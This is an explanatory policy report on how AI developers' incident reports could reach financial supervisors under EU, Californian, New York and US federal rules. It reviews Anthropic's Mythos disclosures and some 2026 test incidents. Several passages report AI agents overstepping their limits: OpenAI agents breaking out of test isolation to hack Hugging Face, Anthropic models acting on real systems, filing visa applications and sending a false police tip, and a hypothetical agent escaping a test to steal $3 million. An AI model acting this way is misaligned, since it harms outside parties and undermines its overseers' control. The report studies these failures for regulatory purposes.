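How easily a bank can replace an AI model depends on how the bank uses it. A bank whose cloud platform offers several developers' models can switch between them without moving its data. On this view, models are easier to replace than cloud services, so a developer may fail DORA's fourth criterion. This objection is much stronger for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours than for a payment agent, because a bank that spent four months testing the agent on one model cannot safely switch to another overnight. That is a reason to consider how banks use a model as well as how many use it.

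Cost and expertise are also concerns. PayTechLaw puts the initial EU team at about 30 supervisors for all 19 providers. Few financial supervisors know how to evaluate a frontier model. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties. Developers would also face overlapping questions from different countries. The cooperation agreement that EU and UK authorities signed in January 2026 should reduce this duplication, but it does not give supervisors the expertise they lack.

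European authorities may also have limited control over American developers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) raised this problem for the cloud providers in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. DORA gives the authorities some leverage, because European financial firms may no longer use a critical provider from outside the EU if it does not set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. But even if a developer sets up a subsidiary, the people who trained the model and the records of its tests may still be in California.

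A more basic limitation is that both regimes deal with the resilience of services that financial firms buy. They suit an outage or a faulty update, but are poorly suited to a new model that can break into banking software, because such a model endangers banks even if none of them is a customer. An overseer could ask a designated developer about the model before its release, but the developer could reasonably answer that an unreleased product is not yet a service to anyone.

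## Do AI laws bring developers' incident reports to financial authorities?

AI laws generally do not bring developers' incident reports to financial authorities. Laws in the European Union and some American states require developers to report their most serious incidents, but usually to an AI office or an emergency agency, which may pass a report on to a financial authority but rarely has to. New York will be an exception from January 2027, because its reports will go to an office inside a financial regulator. From December 2027, European financial supervisors will also receive reports about some of the AI systems that banks and insurers use.

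Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco is testing a new agent on a practice copy of a payment system. On 15 September 2026 the agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a payment company with licences in Ireland and New York, and moves $3 million out of customers' accounts. The company notices the same day and has to report the break-in under DORA. Its final report, due around 19 October, can describe the hack but not identify who was behind it. On 1 December the developer finds evidence of the attack in its own logs and learns that its agent was responsible, which the company's supervisors had wanted to know in October.

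### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

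- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much higher than DORA's. The Dutch bank had to send its supervisor three reports about the faulty payment agent, but the developer would not have had to report the disruption to the AI Office, because it was clearly reversible. The $3 million theft is harder to classify, since the Act does not specify how much property damage counts as serious.

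The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, is more precise. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. A signatory must send its first report within 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the theft counts as a cybersecurity breach, the developer's first report is due by 6 December. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so it does not include the 11 weeks in which the developer noticed nothing.

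The developer may not have to report at all. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the first real test of the rule, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet the hack arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm in the Act. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The Act also mostly exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on an unreleased research model.

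Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer could lawfully send a copy of its report to the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the payment company. The AI Office could also share the report with the Central Bank, since the Act's confidentiality rules allow authorities to exchange information. But Article 55 does not require the AI Office to tell a financial supervisor anything, even when the victim is a financial firm.

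### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems whose uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is not classed as high-risk, so these rules do not cover the Dutch bank's payment agent.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider usually has 15 days after learning of the incident, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. A bank that uses someone else's system must immediately report a serious incident to the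 provider and then to the authority.

Market surveillance authorities check that products on sale comply with EU law, and most do not oversee banking. Article 74 gives this job to the financial supervisor when a financial firm sells or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. A member state can choose another authority, provided the two coordinate. Supervisors of banks in the euro area's common supervision system must also send the European Central Bank, without delay, any findings that may matter for its supervision.

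Suppose the Dutch bank buys a credit-scoring system from a vendor that built it on an AI developer's model, and the system starts discriminating against applicants from one district. The bank would have little reason to report this bias under DORA, but it may well be a serious incident under the AI Act, since unlawful discrimination breaches a duty that protects fundamental rights. The vendor would then have 15 days to report it to the bank's supervisor.

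If the bank had built the system itself, it would be the provider. Article 73 requires less reporting from providers that already report incidents under an equivalent EU law, and DORA is probably such a law. If so, the AI Act would require the bank to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The AI developer is not the provider of the credit-scoring system, so it does not have to report in either case. But if a supervisor investigating the system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply the information within 30 days. A financial authority can therefore get information about a general-purpose model even if the developer has not been designated as a critical supplier. It can do this only to find out whether a high-risk system complies with the Act, so Article 75 would not help the Irish supervisor with the theft.

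None of this helps supervisors yet, because Article 73 currently covers no high-risk systems in finance. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

### California: a billion-dollar threshold

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

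- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

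A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight.

A purely financial incident could therefore count, but the loss would have to be enormous. In 2016, hackers tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. If an AI agent stole the same amount today on its own initiative, the loss would be less than a tenth of California's threshold. The $3 million theft would be reportable only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

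California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it so far.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office may forward incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office could therefore send a report to the Federal Reserve or California's banking regulator, but it does not have to.

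Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. These summaries contain information about the models' capabilities, but a bank supervisor is much less likely to see them because the Office must restrict access to staff who need to know.

### New York: reports to a financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta report that it defines a critical safety incident essentially as California does but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and that an Illinois law taking effect at the same time has the same deadline.

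For finance, the important difference is who receives the reports. New York's oversight office for AI developers is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which licenses and supervises banks, insurers and payment companies, including the one in the example. The department already requires these firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. It will be able to compare a bank's account of an attack with the developer's account of the model used in it, and no other US authority is as well placed to do this.

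Even so, the $3 million theft would probably fall below New York's threshold, as it does below California's. The new office's task is to oversee developers, so it will also need to regularly tell the department's bank examiners what it learns. Being in the same department makes this easier but does not guarantee it.

Narayan proposes that New York use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share developers' confidential safety reports securely with other states. The proposal has practical appeal because state financial regulators already exchange licensing and examination records through shared systems, so they have experience handling companies' confidential information together. The states also would not have to pass new laws, and those without an AI law would get access to information that New York collects.

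But California's reports go to an emergency agency, which would probably need special access to a platform built for financial regulators. The Federal Reserve and foreign supervisors also would not see reports shared among states unless they had access. The proposal would send filed reports to more authorities but would not increase the number filed.

### The federal government: a demand and a voluntary guide

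In September 2026, AI developers in the United States had no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that developers had to rely on rules written for other purposes, such as securities law and state data breach laws. A company that discovered alarming behaviour in a test might have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no data breach or harm to consumers or investors.

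The White House tried to change this on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had used government websites without authorisation. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

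The statement did not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or explain what would happen to a company that did not report one, so it is better understood as a warning than as a rule. Companies have some reason to take the warning seriously, because one of the task force's leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. None of the leaders heads a financial authority, although Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission.

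At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

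The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance that is much more detailed but entirely voluntary. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that use them, which could include banks. Its examples of control incidents include an agent "executing unauthorized financial transactions", so the $3 million theft easily fits the definition. The definition sets no minimum loss and does not require the harm to be serious.

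In the guidance, a control incident is one where an AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident is one where a computer system or its data is the target. The theft is both, but each company knows only part of what happened. The payment company can report that someone broke in, and the developer can report that its agent left the test environment and explain how.

The incident would have been a near-miss if a monitor had stopped the agent while it was still probing for a way out. The guidance covers near-misses because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt. The state laws and the EU's rules on serious incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened. So the agencies could learn about a weak test environment that endangers several banks only if the developer volunteers the information, and a financial authority would still depend on the agencies to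 pass it on.

For actual incidents, the guidance offers another way for information to reach a financial authority, because it asks developers to coordinate with affected parties as well as notify the government. If the developer tells the payment company on 1 December what its agent did, the company can update its supervisors in Dublin and New York with the actual cause rather than a guess. Hoefer notes that the guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause. A bank's final report under DORA needs much the same information. This route does not depend on an AI agency forwarding anything, but it works only when there is an identifiable victim.

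### What Washington has added since October

In November the task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). It also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, which would include banks. In *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) quotes an unnamed official who presented the relief as a way to get AI developers to report incidents, because the existing standards for regulatory action could discourage them from sharing important information. Either way, it is a recommendation that each agency can decide whether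 to follow. If bank regulators followed it, a bank might be more willing to tell them that an AI agent had failed.

There are also doubts about the agencies that would receive the reports. Staff at the NIST centre that helped write the October guidance have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Developers may be less candid if they expect political staff to read what they send. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists how to share incident information, and how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as future work.

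A binding federal rule on cyber incidents is closer, but it would not fill this gap. A 2022 law told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once it applies, companies will report attacks on their own systems, so the payment company would have to report the theft, if it is large enough to be covered, but the developer whose agent committed it would not.

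PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill in Congress that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, one of them with incident-reporting requirements, but none had reached the House floor.

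By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Incident reports required by New York would therefore still go to the state's financial regulator, while federal financial authorities would depend on another agency to inform them. Hashim and colleagues also report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who might notice incidents that a developer has missed.

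### A duty to forward reports

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for the state and EU regimes. Developers would have to report near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix what went wrong. GovAI also recommends better ways to establish whose agent was responsible, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and a system for sharing lessons across the industry.

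Several of these would help financial supervisors. With better attribution, the payment company might have learned in September whose agent had stolen from it. Reports of incidents in testing would cover the theft whether or not the model was on the market. But none of the seven addresses how a report would get from the AI agency to the regulator of the industry that was harmed.

A modest addition would require any agency that receives a developer's report to inform the relevant financial authority promptly if the incident affected a financial firm or could foreseeably have done so. Developers would not have to file anything extra. They might write more guardedly if they knew that more officials would read their reports, but the agency could send a short summary in most cases. Few incidents would be forwarded at first, because the present thresholds exclude almost everything that has happened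 so far. A forwarding duty would therefore do little in California unless the state also lowered its threshold.

### The routes compared

| Law or measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Route to a financial authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Sharing is possible but not required |
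| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in effect from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system, such as credit scoring | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | Direct: for financial firms' systems, this is normally the financial supervisor |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The Office may forward reports to federal and state agencies |
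| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Direct, though the office must still inform bank examiners |
| Super Intelligence Force demand (October 2026) | Any incident involving a company's models, with no further definition | Immediately | Federal government, those affected and the public | No set route; an affected financial firm can tell its supervisor |
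| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Control incident or near-miss | No binding deadline | The three agencies, and affected parties for incidents | Forwarding by the agencies, or a report by the affected firm |

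## What have AI developers told financial authorities so far?

In 2026, AI developers told some financial authorities what their most powerful models could do, but there is no public sign that they told any authority about incidents. Much of what the authorities learned about capabilities came from Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. The incidents became public between July and October. Most happened during the developers' own tests, and some went unnoticed for months.

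### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos on Tuesday 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human help. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used to run firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

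The makers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic described. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can recompute it to check that the company had them in April. Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could look for flaws and repair them, and did not put it on general sale.

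Any supervisor in the world could read this announcement on the day it came out. It was mostly capability information, with a few repaired flaws as evidence. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) noted that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned financial firms. The closest example was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

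### The meeting at the US Treasury

Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with some US officials, including officials from CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and from the NIST centre that tests AI models, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Neither body is a financial authority. But on the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large US banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The Treasury had therefore probably heard about the model before the public did, though it is unclear who told it.

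Bessent and Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the meeting at short notice. Many of them were already in Washington for an industry event. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Bloomberg does not mention anyone from Anthropic at the meeting. In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that his concern about AI arose partly from threats to the systems that carry money between US banks.

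Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs before the release. Both reasons may be true. If Hassett was right, the US government had some influence over the release, and no other government is known to have had any.

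### How other countries found out

Authorities elsewhere seem to have learned of Mythos from the announcement or the news. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on Friday 10 April. At Columbia University on Tuesday 14 April, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, described waking up, "I think it was last Friday", to the news that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That Friday was three days after the announcement. His remark suggests that Anthropic had not told him in advance, though an offhand remark is weak evidence.

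The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* places the American bank meeting after Bailey's speech, but it happened a week before the speech. The same article describes a briefing on Mythos for UK banks within days of the speech. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* reports that British regulators had also been summoning banks to discuss the risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic took part in any of these meetings or whether officials were passing on what they had read.

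In April, Anthropic offered one piece of information that a bank supervisor could use directly. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told a Semafor conference that Mythos was "not a special model". He expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and Chinese open-source models to match it within a year and a half. If he is right, by about October 2027 anyone will be able to download a model like Mythos and run it where no developer can see how they use it. Clark is an interested party, but his forecast gives supervisors a date to plan for, which a list of repaired flaws does not.

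The FSB first responded by gathering information from its members. Its representatives discussed Mythos on Wednesday 15 April, during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main risk-monitoring committee, said the FSB would share what it gathered "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. He added that there was no immediate attack or crisis.

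Pooling information this way helps only if some members know more than others. The US authorities may have had something to add. But if most of the other members had read only the same announcement, they had little to tell each other, and the FSB still needed to hear from Anthropic.

### What supervisors did with the information

Even so, several supervisors acted quickly. On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that the email named Mythos, though regulators rarely name products. The regulator wrote that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Banks used to count on days or weeks between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack exploiting it. The email became public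 only in July, through an access-to-information request, and officials had blacked out parts of it.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that the Fed would keep considering how to supervise such capabilities as it learned more about Mythos and about other models due in the coming weeks and months, according to GARP, an association of risk managers.

The UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA followed with a joint statement on 15 May, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. In the version the FCA published, the authorities judged that current frontier models could already do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, much faster and at lower cost. They wanted firms to fix more flaws and fix them faster, using automation where appropriate, and to take account of old systems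 that their makers no longer support. The authorities cited no tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much this judgement relied on information from developers.

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, 20 May 2026). The pause let the banks' security staff repair systems instead of answering examiners, but the examiners learned less about the banks' defences while the danger was growing.

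A general description of a model can be enough for a supervisor to act on. But the supervisors were relying heavily on what the developer told them. The Fed, for example, was still asking for access to Mythos in mid-July.

### Did Anthropic brief the FSB?

Bailey raised the main issue in his Columbia speech when he asked to what extent the model could identify weaknesses in other systems that attackers could then exploit. He later asked Anthropic to answer this question in front of the FSB's members. In *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, Palyekar and Parashuraman (2026) write that the *Financial Times* reported on Monday 18 May, almost six weeks after Mythos was announced, that the company would do so.

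It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place. Anthropic did not comment on the report at the time, and an FSB spokesperson said only that the organisation "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms". The FSB's members discussed frontier AI when they met in London two weeks later, on 1 June. The published summary (Financial Stability Board, 2026) does not mention Anthropic or a briefing. It does include a warning that efforts to repair software may add to problems if firms rush them or do them badly. Anthropic could have raised that point, as could a bank with experience of failed updates.

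The content is therefore also unknown, apart from what the press reported in advance. Anthropic was to present what Mythos could do and the weaknesses it had found in the global financial system. Retail Banker International lists China and Saudi Arabia among the countries represented at the FSB, along with the United States and its allies. A developer could safely tell all of them how good its model is at breaking into a certain type of software, but it would have strong reasons not to give them all a list of unrepaired flaws in payment systems. If the briefing did take place, it was probably closer to the "high-level briefings" that, according to the same report, Anthropic had agreed to give some institutions outside the United States, including the European Commission.

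Bailey's concern about frontier AI kept growing. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that on 14 July he called it "the big new development" for financial stability and said that AI had risen very rapidly among the risks the Bank of England assigns staff to. By the end of August he was warning the G20 about it.

In October, around the time of the IMF and World Bank annual meetings, Anthropic called for binding government rules on AI and closer cooperation with the financial sector over the next 12 months, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). It warned about the speed of cyberattacks, banks' reliance on the same suppliers and unequal access to defensive tools.

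### OpenAI and Google

There appears to be no public record of OpenAI or Google giving a financial authority a briefing like the one Bailey requested from Anthropic. Their known contacts were with Congress. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the staff of a House committee on Thursday 23 April about their recent models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, which was releasing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages, held several such briefings that week. Both companies were also working to give federal agencies access to their models.

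Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, testified for the company on 4 June at a House hearing on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. Her prepared text is *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026). Supervisors in any country can read public testimony, but so can attackers, so a company will leave out anything that might help them.

Financial authorities may have heard less from OpenAI and Google partly because they had less reason to ask. They directed their questions to Anthropic because it had publicly described its own model as a danger to the world's software. Yet if Clark was right that Mythos was not special, supervisors needed the same information from Anthropic's competitors. The FSB seems to have recognised this. *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026) reports that two days after the news of the planned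 briefing, an FSB official broadened the message, welcoming contact with AI developers in general.

In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a letter on cyber defence, described in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories predicted that attackers would use AI in more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months, and argued that defenders had limited time to use AI to fix old weaknesses. A bank supervisor would learn nothing new about any particular model from these statements.

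### Incidents in the developers' own tests

By then, developers also had to explain what their models had actually done. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, as Narayan describes. OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July.

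Two days later, Anthropic began to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three in which its models had acted against real systems outside the test. These figures come from a September letter to Anthropic by US congressman Casar (2026), who complained that its answers to his earlier questions were incomplete. In one case, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was not real. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

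The October disclosures concerned less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Separately, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

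| Event | Happened | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Warning signs in late May; date for the break-in unclear | Unclear | 21 July; full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic models act against outside systems (first three cases) | First case in April, another in June | In a review that began on 23 July | Unclear | Late July |
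| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Unclear | Anthropic told the government; date unclear | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

The longest known delays came before the developer noticed anything. Anthropic's first case went undetected for about three months. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice the false tip, and then perhaps another week or two to tell the police, who criticised the delay. Better monitoring could have saved two months in that case, while a legal deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have saved a few days.

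At OpenAI, by contrast, a team saw the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it, so the people who might have stopped the tests did not learn how serious it was. OpenAI said in its August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. In the terms used for banks, OpenAI had a near-miss in May and an incident in July. If another developer had known about the near-miss in May, it might have checked its own tests two months earlier. Anthropic started looking for cases of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would otherwise have caught them.

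There is no sign that either company told a financial authority about any of these events. That is not necessarily a failing, because no known victim was a financial firm. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, and Anthropic reported the visa applications to the US government. But a financial supervisor would still have wanted to hear about some of these events, because an agent that switches from a practice form to the real one could do the same with a payment form. Casar said Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including how one of its models had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

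### The attack on South Korean banks

The hack on South Korean banks is the only case here in which the known victims were financial firms. CrowdStrike said it had likely involved Claude Code and a Chinese-developed agent. Anand and colleagues, who report CrowdStrike's finding, do not say whether Anthropic had noticed the misuse first, whether it warned the banks, or when the South Korean authorities found out. The banks could see that someone had broken in. Anthropic may have had records of what the attacker asked Claude Code to do, but not necessarily of what the other agent did. The Chinese developer may have had no records if the attacker ran its agent on a private machine.

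A supervisor trying to protect other banks would want to combine this information quickly. Anthropic could help by checking whether its records match the times and methods of the break-in, which might confirm or rule out what CrowdStrike called "likely". If they matched, Anthropic could also look for the same person's activity against banks that had not yet noticed anything. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic did either.

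### How well does voluntary disclosure work?

The developers' record looks better compared with what the law required, since no rule obliged Anthropic to tell a financial authority about Mythos. The company publicly described the danger and held back a product it could have sold. It also searched its own records for failures and published what it found. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would appear to have a cleaner record, so the number of incidents a company has published is a poor measure of how safe its models are.

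Voluntary disclosure left financial authorities with very uneven information. Some US officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic before the company announced it, while the chair of the FSB had to ask for a briefing afterwards. Many other countries asked for briefings or access, and Anthropic agreed to some requests. The countries least likely to get an answer may also need one most. In May, IMF officials warned that attackers may target emerging and developing countries because their defences are often weaker.

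Anthropic was only partly responsible for this. According to Retail Banker International, it had agreed to a White House request not to distribute Mythos more widely. That explains why many foreign banks could not use the model, but it explains the uneven briefings less well, because a company can describe what a model does without providing access to it. But a developer that wants to inform every financial authority has no obvious place to send the information. The closest is the FSB, whose members were still collecting information from each other a week after the announcement.

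Companies also have more reason to talk about capabilities than about incidents. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system is frightening but also impressive, and customers may want to buy it. An incident, such as a model sending a false tip to the police, gives them no reason to buy. Hoefer adds that a candid incident report can be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. If reporting is voluntary, supervisors will therefore probably learn more about what models can do than about what has gone wrong with them.

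Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the limits of its test environment, and whether the company had told anyone about each case. As of 2 September, he had no answer to either question. Without that number, a supervisor cannot tell whether nearly all incidents have been published or only a small fraction.

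## What could developers tell financial authorities that banks cannot?

Developers could tell financial authorities what an attacker could do with their models, what has gone wrong in tests and across all their customers, and when they are about to change or withdraw a model. They could also say which financial firms and vendors buy a model, and who has tried to use it against banks. A bank knows some of this, but only as far as it affects the bank itself. Developers often do not know what a bank uses a model for, so an authority needs information from both.

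### What banks cannot see

The best evidence comes from the IIF's surveys of financial firms. The share of surveyed firms that use third parties to develop AI rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, according to the IIF's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the FSB in July 2026. In 2025, 58% of firms said they required the same validation (checks that a model works as intended) for outside models as for their own. In practice they often checked outside models less thoroughly, because they could not get the information. More than half still could not check both equally well in 2026, and most faced four constraints:

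- limited access to the model's architecture or engineering details
- little insight into how the supplier updates or retrains the model
- limited access to the training data
- no way to test the model's performance independently

Some of these gaps matter more to a supervisor than others. Developers would be most reluctant to share architecture and training data, which would probably also help least. Even an expert who had both could not tell from them whether a payment agent will start blocking ordinary payments. In an example in the FSB's June draft, the supplier of a language model admits that it does not fully understand how the model produces its outputs. Information about updates and test results is much more useful, and developers already have it.

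The IIF's complaint that suppliers change their products without notice is weaker evidence than its survey results, because the IIF gave no figure for how often this happens.

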